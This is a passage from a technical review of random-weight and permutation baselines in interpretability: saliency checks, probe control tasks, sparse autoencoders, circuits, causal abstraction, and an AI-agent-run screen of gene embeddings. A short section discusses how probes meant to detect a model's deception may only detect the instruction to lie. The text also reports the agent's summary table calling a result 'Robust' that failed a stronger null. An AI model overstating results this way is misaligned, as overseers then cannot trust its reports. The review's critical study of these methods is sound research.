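Here $m$ compares the average values of the two patches and is at most 1, cov and var are covariance and variance, and $c$ is a small constant. If either map is pure noise, the covariance is about zero. With variances of 0.05 and $c = 0.0009$, the fraction is then about 0.009, and SSIM can't be higher than that. A map that never contained any information would therefore pass the test, because it would appear to change almost completely after randomisation. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, which helps them pass.

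The order of randomisation matters too. When the upper layers $g$ are random and the lower layers $\phi$ are still trained, the network computes $g(\phi(x))$. If $\phi(x)$ does not depend on the surface of a lake in the image, the output cannot depend on it for any $g$, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past it, change even less. Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, an image classifier with skip connections, and found that the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores. An accurate map should change little if the network still computes nearly the same function.

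This argument doesn't apply to the last stage, when no trained layer remains, and guided backpropagation failed there as well. Failing on a fully random network is therefore a good reason not to trust a method's map of an ordinary photograph. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, a 2021 re-test, found that every method that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified was sensitive to the weights. But it also suggests that random weights may make the network's function less smooth and so add noise to its gradients, which could itself change the maps. This objection applies at every stage, so passing the test is only weak evidence that a method's maps can be trusted.

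Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found low similarity between a new image classifier's saliency maps before and after its weights were randomised, and took this as a sign that the maps highlight the regions the model uses. Maps of pure noise would also have low similarity, so that conclusion needs separate evidence, such as the blurring test.

### Control tasks and selectivity

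A probe is a new classifier trained on the network's activations, and its accuracy may come mostly from what it learns during that training. Suppose the task is to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe can learn that the vector for "walk" goes with "verb" without learning anything about the word's role in the sentence.

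Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a control task. The task gives every distinct word a random label from the same set of 45 parts of speech, in roughly the real proportions, and the word keeps that label wherever it occurs. The probe therefore has to recognise each word and remember its label, and it can only guess at words that were not in its training data. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

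A control task gives every occurrence of a word the same label, so it measures how well a probe could do by memorising words. Shuffling the labels of individual occurrences doesn't measure this, because a probe can't predict the shuffled labels on new sentences.

Hewitt and Liang tested ELMo, a 2018 language model whose vector for each word depends on the sentence. They also tested a version that passed ELMo's trained word vectors through untrained layers with random weights. The accuracies below are percentages, and some of the control accuracies come from subtracting the reported selectivity from the task accuracy.

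| Layer | Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trained layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| First trained layer | 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| First trained layer | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Second trained layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on real labels, but more than 20 points better at memorising arbitrary labels. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a large probe did slightly better on the control than on real grammar (93.0% against 92.3%). Dropout, a common way to stop a network from memorising, made little difference to the large part-of-speech probes, but reducing the hidden layer to 10 units helped.

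The probe on the second trained layer is only slightly more accurate than the probe on the untrained network (96.6% against 96.3%). Hewitt and Liang argue that the second layer's probe must rely more on something the model learned about parts of speech, because its lower control accuracy shows that words are harder to identify from that layer.

This is plausible, but the untrained network also has a selectivity of 20.6. Its layers have learned nothing about grammar, although the word vectors fed into them come from training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, presents high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. But high selectivity is not enough to support claims about what particular layers have learned. A linear probe can learn real parts of speech more easily than arbitrary labels merely because the word vectors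 already place similar words close together.

Control accuracy can also mislead in the other direction. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the separate classifier with a prompt that makes the language model itself produce the labels. It scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, but other experiments in the paper suggested otherwise. A high control score may therefore mean that the network makes word identity easy to read, rather than that the probe is too powerful.

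### Whether to limit the probe

Pimentel and colleagues made a more basic objection in 2020, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They argued that there is no principled reason to limit a probe's capacity. Let $T$ be the part of speech and $R$ the network's representation. The information that $R$ contains about $T$ is

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ measures the uncertainty about the label and $H(T \mid R)$ the uncertainty that remains once we know $R$. A probe's average loss on new data, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label, can't be lower than $H(T \mid R)$ in expectation. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and a better probe gives a tighter one. Deliberately weakening the probe makes the estimate worse.

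The same mathematics is a problem for probing in general. A network computes its representation $R$ from the sentence $S$, and computation can't add information about a grammatical property $T$ that wasn't in the sentence, so $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$. A random network that maps every sentence to a different vector reaches this limit, so in this sense training can't give a network more information about grammar than random weights do.

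The objection is correct if the question is how much information the activations contain. Usually, though, researchers want to know whether training has made a property easy to read, and then the limit on the probe is part of the claim. For example, they might claim that a linear probe can read the property from 500 examples, which an untrained network can fail to match. According to Hewitt and Liang, Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that untrained networks almost matched trained ones on part of speech when the probe had plenty of data, but fell well behind when it had little. Probe accuracy at several training set sizes is therefore more informative than a single score.

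Later work has adapted control tasks to properties other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The experimenters therefore used a matched permutation control, shuffling the success labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, so position alone can't explain their performance. The average AUROC advantage was 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

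### Sentiment and parts of speech in BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, later at ICML 2026) applies the random-weight baseline to three common probing tasks. For the first, sentiment classification, the researchers averaged each BERT layer's activations over a sentence and trained a linear probe to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They used 1,000 sentences with ten-fold cross-validation, and repeated this with 20 copies of BERT that had new random weights.

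Every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random-weight copies. The gap between the trained model and the copies did grow towards the later layers.

With only 20 copies, a layer could pass at the 0.05 level only by beating all of them, so one random network that did well by chance was enough to make it fail. The 2026 version of the paper repeats the experiment with 100 copies, which lets a layer pass at an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 even if up to four copies match it. Still no layer passes, so the small number of copies doesn't explain the original result.

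This probe's success is not evidence that BERT learned sentiment, though BERT may still have learned something about it. With 1,000 test sentences, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points from the choice of sentences alone, so a small advantage from training could go unnoticed. Averaging over the sentence also discards much of what a trained model might add, such as the effect of "not" on "good".

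The second task was to predict part of speech. The experimenters trained one probe per layer on individual words from 500 sentences of CoNLL-2003, a standard set of annotated news text. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found. When compared with 20 random copies, only the middle layers remained significant, and their advantage was much smaller than it was over the usual baseline of always guessing the most common label. Some of the structure in the middle layers therefore comes from training.

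### Why random networks support good probes

A random network does well on these tasks because it passes on which words it received. Suppose every word has its own random vector of length 1 in 768 dimensions, the size of BERT's vectors in these experiments. Choose five positive words and five negative ones, and let the probe's direction be the sum of the positive words' vectors minus the sum of the negative words'. For a sentence of 20 different words, the probe's score multiplied by 20 is

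$$(\text{positive words}) - (\text{negative words}) + \text{noise}.$$

The noise comes from overlaps between the vectors of different words. Random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each overlap is small, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. If the only sentiment word in the sentence is "awful", there are 10 × 20 − 1 = 199 such overlaps, and the noise has a standard deviation of $0.036 \times \sqrt{199} \approx 0.51$. The rest of the score is −1, so the probe, which has learned a list of good and bad words, gets the sign right about 97% of the time even though the vectors are meaningless.

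Random layers also preserve these vectors reasonably well, because each transformer block adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. Parts of speech are even easier to predict, since many words nearly always have the same label.

Randomly rotating the activations, another null that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends for interpretability in general, can't test whether a linear probe can find a property. A linear probe retrained after the rotation is as accurate as before, because the best direction rotates with the data. Random rotation can still test claims about particular neurons.

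### Place coordinates in language models

The third experiment concerns a more ambitious claim, that language models learn linear representations of space and time, which would be an ingredient of a model of the world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark based this claim on linear probes they trained to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of events from a model's activations.

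Probes for geography were not new. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) compared such probes with ones trained on randomly permuted targets, and measured the improvement as

$$1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the permuted task}}.$$

This score is 0 for a probe that does no better than it does on permuted targets and 1 for a perfect probe. Permutation controls for chance, but it also breaks any link between a place's name and its location. A probe can beat this control just by learning that many places starting with "San" are in the Americas.

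*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a stricter control on Pythia-160m, comparing the trained model with copies that have random blocks but keep the trained token embeddings. The experimenters averaged the activations over the tokens of each place name and predicted latitude and longitude with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. They scored the probe by $R^2$, the share of the variation in coordinates that it predicts.

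The first version of the paper gives an $R^2$ of about 0.12 for the raw token embeddings but reports that random blocks decrease it to about 0.38, which is impossible. The 2026 version corrects the 0.12 to 0.45, which makes the decrease possible, and raises the number of random copies from 20 to 100.

Almost half of the variation in coordinates was therefore readable from the input to the first block. By the last layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the copies with random blocks. The standard deviation measures the spread in the random copies' scores, which vary so little that 25 standard deviations can be a small difference. If it were 0.003, for example, the difference would be 0.075. The paper describes the improvement as slight.

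Random blocks scramble the embeddings, so a trained model can beat their score of 0.38 just by scrambling them less. The trained layers have to beat the raw embeddings' score of 0.45 to show that the blocks compute something new about location.

Word vectors that ignore context are another relevant baseline. Karkada and colleagues derive how coordinates become linearly readable in word2vec, which has no transformer blocks, if place names occur together less often the farther apart the places are. Being able to read coordinates from a language model is therefore not enough to show that it has built a map in any richer sense.

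The original observation still stands, because coordinates can be read from the activations. The control weakens the idea that later layers produce most of the coordinate information, but so far only for a small model. Gurnee and Tegmark's main results came from Llama-2 models with at least 7 billion parameters, where the blocks may well contribute more.

### Baselines for truth and deception probes

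Some researchers hope to use probes to detect whether a model treats a statement as true, or whether it is being deceptive. These probes, too, may only detect the words in the input. If the true statements in a dataset are mostly about cities and the false ones mostly about medicine, a classifier that sees only the text can separate them, and so can a probe on a network with random weights.

Using the same words in the true and false statements removes this shortcut. For example, "Paris is in France" and "Tokyo is in Japan" are true, while "Paris is in Japan" and "Tokyo is in France" are false. A linear classifier whose only input is which words are present gives each word a fixed score and adds the scores up. Both pairs contain the same words, so their totals are equal, and no choice of scores can put both true statements above both false ones. A probe that separates them, even for cities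 that weren't in its training data, must be using more than a list of words.

Co-occurrence is still a possible explanation. "Paris" appears near "France" far more often than near "Japan", and a model could represent that two words belong together without representing that a statement is true. Negated statements can help distinguish these possibilities, since "Paris is not in France" is false even though "Paris" and "France" often appear together. If the probe classifies that statement as true, it has probably learned word association.

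Deception is harder to control for, because it depends on what the model was told as well as what it writes. Activations during a reply contain traces of the prompt, so a probe may only be detecting an instruction to lie. A fair text-only classifier has to see the whole prompt as well as the reply. If that classifier matches the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model represents its own deception, though the model may still do so.

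## Random baselines for sparse autoencoders, circuits and activation descriptions

Unlike a probe, which tests for a property the researcher has already named, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It breaks a network's activations into thousands of features, and the researcher works out afterwards what each one represents. This can turn up things nobody thought to look for, but it can also produce sensible-looking features from a network that has learned nothing. Circuits and written descriptions of activations have similar problems.

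### Training and scoring an SAE

SAEs rest on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and using only a few directions at a time. Researchers usually train an SAE on the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. For an activation $x$, the encoder computes the strength of each feature, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

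$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The list $h$ is often 16 to 64 times as long as $x$, and each column of $W_D$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i h_i,$$

where the first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises active features. The columns of $W_D$ have to keep a fixed length, because otherwise the SAE could halve every $h_i$ and double every column, which lowers the penalty without changing anything else.

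The penalty also makes every feature come out too weak. If the activation is exactly $a$ times one feature's direction, the loss is $(a-h)^2 + \lambda h$, which is smallest at $h = a - \lambda/2$, so features weaker than $\lambda/2$ disappear. A newer design, TopK, avoids this shrinkage by keeping the $k$ strongest features and setting the rest to zero.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an SAE of unlimited size could give every possible activation its own feature, and so reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time. Researchers therefore also measure whether people could understand the features. There are too many to read by hand, so a language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description of the feature. A judge, also a language model, then uses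 the description to predict which new passages activate the feature.

The meaning of the score depends on the mix of passages. The SAEBench test uses 14 per feature, 10 random and 4 that activate the feature, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right about 71% of the time. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured an average of 84% on this test for a widely used SAE. The score also depends on how well the first model writes descriptions. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) argue that this is hard to separate from how interpretable the features are.

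### SAEs on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- a copy with random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
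- a similar copy that kept the trained token embeddings and unembeddings;
- the model as it was before training began;
- the trained model with a new random vector in place of each token's embedding, so that a word never had the same embedding twice.

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features. The judge then received passages with some tokens marked and classified the marks as right or wrong for the feature.

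In the largest model, the AUROC scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the version with inconsistent embeddings scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) that automated scores distinguished trained from random single-layer transformers.

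The version with inconsistent embeddings is a weak control because its activations contain no information about the text, so no description could predict them. Its low score shows that the judge isn't guessing well by luck, but not whether a feature comes from training.

The features themselves differed more than the scores did. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model with fully random weights, one feature was active on the token "Christian", whether the passage concerned church leaders or Hans Christian Andersen. In the trained model, a feature at layer 8 was active on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about local economic development. To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

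$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A feature that is active only on "Christian" has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. It was generally lower in the random ones, and their features did not become more complex in later layers. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well, and averaging the scores hides these features.

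The paper was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but its later title describes the results more accurately. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that an SAE has found learned computation. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

### Why sparse text gives readable features

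Text is already sparse, because each position holds one token out of tens of thousands. Suppose that an activation is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a list of mostly zeros that records which words or concepts are present, the columns of $D$ are their directions, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A layer with random weights $W$ turns this into

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

Only the directions are new, and the list $z$ is unchanged. An SAE can find these directions just as it could find the old ones. If one of the new directions belongs to "Christian", the description "the word Christian" will predict that feature almost perfectly.

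This argument is incomplete because real layers also contain nonlinear steps. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random networks and found that the output could look sparser than the input. Even Gaussian noise, which has no sparse structure, came out fairly sparse. Random networks may therefore create some of this structure as well as preserve it, and it is unclear from these experiments which effect matters more in language models.

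In chess, by contrast, Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A knight fork depends on where several pieces stand, so a feature that responds to a single move in the game record can't detect it. Random weights are therefore a much easier baseline to beat when the concept isn't visible in any one token.

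### Tests that separate trained and random models

SAEBench includes a smaller comparison of layer 10 of Pythia-1B before and after training. Probes on the raw activations reached 94% accuracy with the trained model and 84% with the random one. Karvonen and colleagues then used sparse probing, which limits the classifier to one or a few SAE features. Features from the trained model did significantly better, while those from the random model were about as good as raw activation values, or worse. The automated interpretability scores differed only slightly.

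The random model scored better than the trained one on Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP). This test trains a probe for each of several classes, such as professions, and deletes the SAE features most relevant to one class. The score is the accuracy that this class's probe loses, minus the average accuracy the other probes lose. Karvonen and colleagues warn against treating the result as a fault in the test, because probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy. But a less accurate probe has less accuracy to lose, which on its own should lower the score. Perhaps the random model's features are so tied to single words that deleting the ones for "teeth" and "dental" harms only the dentist probe.

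Chanin's later audit gives more reason to distrust TPP. On Gemma 2 2B, TPP scores fell as SAEs trained for longer when the test deleted 50 or more features. Chanin also used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, which made each SAE's true quality measurable. At the standard setting of 10 deleted features, TPP barely correlated with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones. Another SAEBench test, Spurious Correlation Removal, ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Sparse probing was a much better test, particularly a version with 113 datasets instead of 5.

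### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. In one baseline, the decoder's directions were random and fixed during training. In another, the encoder was random, so training could change each feature's activation threshold but not what the feature responded to. In a third, the "soft-frozen" decoder could move, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

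Korznikov and colleagues report that these baselines match fully trained SAEs. The baselines score 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72, and 0.73 on causal editing, compared with 0.72, though the probing and editing scores come from different baselines. The table's scores are averages over three runs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, for SAEs with 73,728 features, about 160 of them active at a time.

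| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Causal editing tests whether swapping features can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still associates Paris with French. The score averages success at making the intended change and success at leaving other facts alone. An edit that does nothing gets about 0 for the first and 1 for the second, or 0.5 overall, so the frozen decoder's 0.554 is poor. No SAE worked for editing at layer 19, so the fully trained ones scored about the same as the others, between 0.49 and 0.52.

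Only the soft-frozen decoder equals the trained SAE at editing, and it isn't really random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point $u$ can be $0.8u + 0.6f$, where $f$ is any unit vector at right angles to $u$. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, almost every concept's direction is nearly at right angles to $u$, so the decoder can learn a direction with a cosine of about 0.6 to the concept. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of matching a given concept exactly, but it can still be much closer to the concept than a random direction would be.

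Automated interpretability and sparse probing scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder is therefore a weak control, since the encoder can still learn. Freezing the encoder is a fairer test. About 30% of the features in that version scored above 0.7 for interpretability, whereas the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90.

The frozen encoder's 0.638 for probing is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that, with 73,728 features, some will match any given concept by chance. The best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of about 0.09 with a given concept. If the ideal direction separated two classes with 97.7% accuracy, and activations varied equally in every direction, the best random one would reach about 57%. Chance can therefore explain part of the result. The random encoder's inputs are also activations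 from a trained language model, which vary much more in some directions than in others.

The scores are also noisy. For one-feature probing, the trained SAE beat the frozen decoder by 0.029, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.054 across the three runs, which is consistent with both no advantage from training and an advantage of 0.08. But across all the models, layers and baselines, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines match trained SAEs, although the differences are smaller than many users of SAEs would expect.

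The artificial data in the same paper are stronger evidence against relying on reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. Three kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but one of them, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200 directions. TopK recovered 99.9%, so it was possible to recover the directions from these data. In a second test, some directions were much more common than others, as concepts are in real text. All four kinds of SAE then explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common ones.

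Random dictionaries can also test whether an SAE learns the same features when trained from a different random seed. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the similarity between two SAEs' directions with the similarity between random directions. With limited training, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity was still within 1.5% of the random level.

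These controls need careful matching. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) specified in advance that the claim in its title would stand only if SAE features significantly beat a random encoder of the same size on at least 12 of 16 comparisons. The random encoder averaged almost as many active features as the SAE (122.6 against 127.8), but its median was only 50, and 11% of its features were never active on the sample used for matching. An SAE could beat such a baseline partly because its features have individually adjusted thresholds.

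### Several circuits for one behaviour

Researchers test whether a circuit carries out a task by disabling the rest of the network and checking whether the behaviour survives. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to search exhaustively and showed that several incompatible explanations can pass this test.

A network with four hidden units is enough to show the problem. It has to decide whether two inputs $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, are different:

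$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1),$$

$$y = \tfrac12 h_1 + \tfrac12 h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3 - h_4.$$

The network answers "different" if $y$ is above ¼. With only $h_1$ and $h_2$, $y$ is ½ when the inputs differ and 0 otherwise, so every answer is right. The same is true with only $h_3$ and $h_4$. But the two pairs use different methods. The first checks whether either input is larger than the other, while the second counts the ones and sets the total to 0 if there are two. A researcher who found only one pair would have a complete and faithful circuit, but would be wrong to call it the network's only method.

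*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) proposed formal tests of, among other things, whether a circuit reproduces the behaviour it is meant to explain better than random circuits do, and whether removing it does more damage than removing random ones. Hand-built circuits passed, while circuits discovered in trained language models met the criteria to varying degrees.

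In the four-unit network, the other four pairs each give at least one wrong answer, so each of the two good circuits would look special compared with a random pair. But removing either one leaves the network's answers unchanged, because the other still produces them. Testing removal as well as faithfulness therefore shows that neither circuit fully explains the network.

Random circuits can also be too weak a comparison. Researchers usually find a circuit by searching through many candidates, and the best of many will beat a typical random one even if there is no real mechanism. A stricter control would run the same search on a network with random weights, or for an arbitrary task, and compare the best circuit from each search.

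### Causal abstraction on random networks

Researchers use causal abstraction to test the more detailed claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. They need an alignment map, which translates the network's hidden state into the algorithm's variables and back. They run the network on a base input, replace one variable with its value from a source input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy.

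Sutter et al. (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the alignment map can be any invertible function. Their experiments included language models with random weights, which could not work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Alignment maps still matched these models to an algorithm for that task with 100% interchange-intervention accuracy, meaning that swapping in internal states from other inputs always produced the output the algorithm would give.

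A simplified argument shows how this is possible. Suppose that each input gives a different hidden state, as it normally does even in a random network, and that the map translates the state for input $x$ into two copies of a code that identifies $x$. The first copy is the variable to replace. After the swap, the first copy identifies the source input and the second identifies the base input. No real input produces this combination, so the map can translate it back into any hidden state, including one from which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. The match with the algorithm then comes entirely from the map, much as a powerful probe can memorise its labels.

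A linear map removes this freedom. If the variable occupies some set of directions, and $P$ is the projection onto them, the hidden state after the swap has to be

$$h_{\text{base}} + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

Once the researcher chooses $P$, the trained network determines the output for every pair of inputs. The test can now fail, so passing it is informative. However, the test assumes that the network stores its variables along straight directions, and a linear map may miss a real algorithm if the network stores them in some other way. A more flexible map is still useful if the same kind of map, trained with the same data, does much worse on a random network and the result holds for new inputs.

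### Descriptions of activations in words

Some researchers use a second language model to describe a target model's activations in words or answer questions about them. They hope to learn what the target knows or intends. But an activation also contains information about much of the text the target has just read. If that text is about a bank robbery, a description that mentions crime may only summarize the text.

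In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li and colleagues found that models could do well on existing benchmarks without access to the target's activations. In further experiments, the descriptions often reflected the describer's own knowledge instead of the target's. For example, if the target has read "the capital of Australia is" and the describer mentions Canberra, the describer may have recognised the question and supplied the answer itself.

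As with deception probes, the basic control is therefore a version that sees only the text. It should match the describer that sees the activation in capability and training, since a weaker control would be too easy to beat.

A better benchmark would use questions that a describer can't answer from the text alone. Suppose a researcher trains two copies of a model on different secret words and gives both the same prompt, which mentions neither word. A describer given only the prompt has the same input in both cases, so it can't tell the copies apart with better than 50% accuracy. If a describer given the activations does better, it must be using a difference between the two models. That wouldn't show that it had identified the secret word from the activations, because training could have changed them in other ways. To test that, the researcher could ask the describer to name the secret words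 of new copies, trained on words it has never had to name before.

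## Matched permutation tests on gene embeddings in single-cell models

A random-weight baseline can show that structure comes from training, but not which property of the training data produced it. In models of gene activity, the main property to rule out is co-expression, as in the earlier example of 1,000 gene pairs. In February 2026, Kendiukhov tried to separate co-expression from regulation in scGPT by testing 141 hypotheses about the model's gene embeddings against increasingly strong null controls.

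### How scGPT and Geneformer represent genes

scGPT and Geneformer are transformers trained on single-cell RNA sequencing, which counts the RNA molecules from each gene in individual cells. scGPT receives a cell as a set of genes with their activity levels, and learns by predicting levels that the training procedure has hidden. Geneformer receives a ranking of the cell's genes by activity. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), a study of both models, used a scGPT with 12 layers and 512 numbers per gene, trained on about 33 million cells, and a Geneformer with 18 layers and 1,152 numbers per gene.

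A gene's vector depends on the other genes in the cell, so the embedding Kendiukhov got by averaging over cells depends on the mix of cells in the sample. Suppose a gene's vector is (2, 0) in T cells and (0, 2) in B cells. Its embedding is (1, 1) in a sample with equal numbers of both, but (1.8, 0.2) in a sample with 90% T cells and 10% B cells. Results can therefore differ between tissues even though the model's weights are the same.

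A companion paper, Kendiukhov's *Multi-Dimensional Spectral Geometry of Biological Knowledge in Single-Cell Transformer Representations* (2026), shows how easily this process can go wrong. Of 4,803 gene positions, only 209 matched named genes in the biological databases, and 14 of those were missing from scGPT's vocabulary. The vectors for all 14 were zero in every layer, so if they had stayed in the analysis, they would have formed a cluster of identical points with no biological meaning.

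### A search run by an AI agent

An AI agent, OpenAI's Codex 5.3, carried out the screen in a loop. In one role it wrote and ran an experiment, then decided whether the hypothesis had passed. In another it read all the results so far and proposed two to four new hypotheses. The loop ran for 52 productive iterations.

The experiments used three random seeds each for immune cells, lung cells and a second lung dataset ("external-lung") held out from tuning. Tests typically involved 160 to 350 genes. The labels came mainly from DoRothEA and TRRUST, two databases of known links between transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on or off) and the genes they control.

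The agent split the genes in two ways, and a finding had to hold in both. In the first split, no transcription factor in the test data appeared in the training data, and in the second, no target gene did. Each split separates only the transcription factors or only the targets, although Kendiukhov writes that together they keep every gene from appearing in both training and test data. A classifier could do well on the first split by learning which targets have many regulators, and on the second by learning which regulators have many targets.

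For most hypotheses, the agent measured the gain in AUROC over a simpler baseline and counted it as a pass if it exceeded the 95th percentile of the gains under the null.

About 70 of the 141 hypotheses had clearly negative results and 30 had inconclusive ones. The other 40 pointed in the predicted direction. Of those, roughly 27 beat their primary null and fewer than 15 passed the strictest audit. If every hypothesis were false and each had a 5% chance of beating its primary null, about seven would do so, so 27 is more than chance would usually produce. But the agent kept proposing variations on whatever had worked, so these aren't 27 separate discoveries.

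### Loops in gene embeddings

Some of the first hypotheses concerned loops, which Kendiukhov measured with persistent homology. This method links any two points closer together than some threshold and fills in the triangle between any three points that are all linked to one another. As the threshold rises, a loop is "born" when a ring of links closes around an empty space, and "dies" when triangles fill that space.

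Four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 form a loop at a distance threshold of 1, when the sides connect them. The loop disappears at √2 ≈ 1.41, when the diagonals appear and triangles fill the square, so its lifetime is 0.41. Total persistence is the sum of the lifetimes of all the loops. Random points also produce short-lived loops, so the total has to be compared with a null.

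Total persistence was significantly higher than under feature shuffling in all 12 layers for the immune and external-lung data, and in the 11 lung layers mentioned earlier. The result was stable across different gene samples and settings. Kendiukhov suggested that such loops might reflect feedback in gene regulation, in which A activates B, B activates C, and C inhibits A.

However, feature shuffling changes much more than loops. In the companion paper, the effective rank of scGPT's last-layer embeddings, roughly the number of directions that hold an appreciable share of the variance, was 1.6 before shuffling and 28.9 after. The real points form a long, thin cloud and the shuffled points a much rounder one, so their total persistence could differ even if the real embeddings contained no unusual loops. A fairer null would be random points with the same covariance as the real embedding, as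 in the surrogate method of Elsayed and Cunningham.

The loops then failed all 24 tests against degree-preserving rewiring, which were spread over six iterations of the control. The screen's summary table lists the loops as "Robust" in one row and the rewiring test as "Failed" in another. Each row is accurate for its own null, but a signal that fails a stronger null is not robust. The companion paper is clearer, listing the loops among its negative results and stating that they did not survive rigorous controls. It also reports a test of 264 feed-forward loops, in which one gene controls another both directly and through an intermediate gene. The intermediate gene did not lie between the other two in the embedding. Feed-forward loops differ from the feedback loops that Kendiukhov had in mind, but the result does not support the idea that the geometry mirrors small regulatory circuits.

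The p-value of 0.006 for the strongest lung layer is too small to come from a single run of 20 shuffles. It also doesn't match the reported z-score of 3.21, which would give a p-value of about 0.0007 under a normal distribution.

### What rewiring a neighbour graph tests

Failing the rewiring test sounds like proof that the loops come from node degree. But rewiring can create loops as well as destroy them. The number of independent cycles in a graph is

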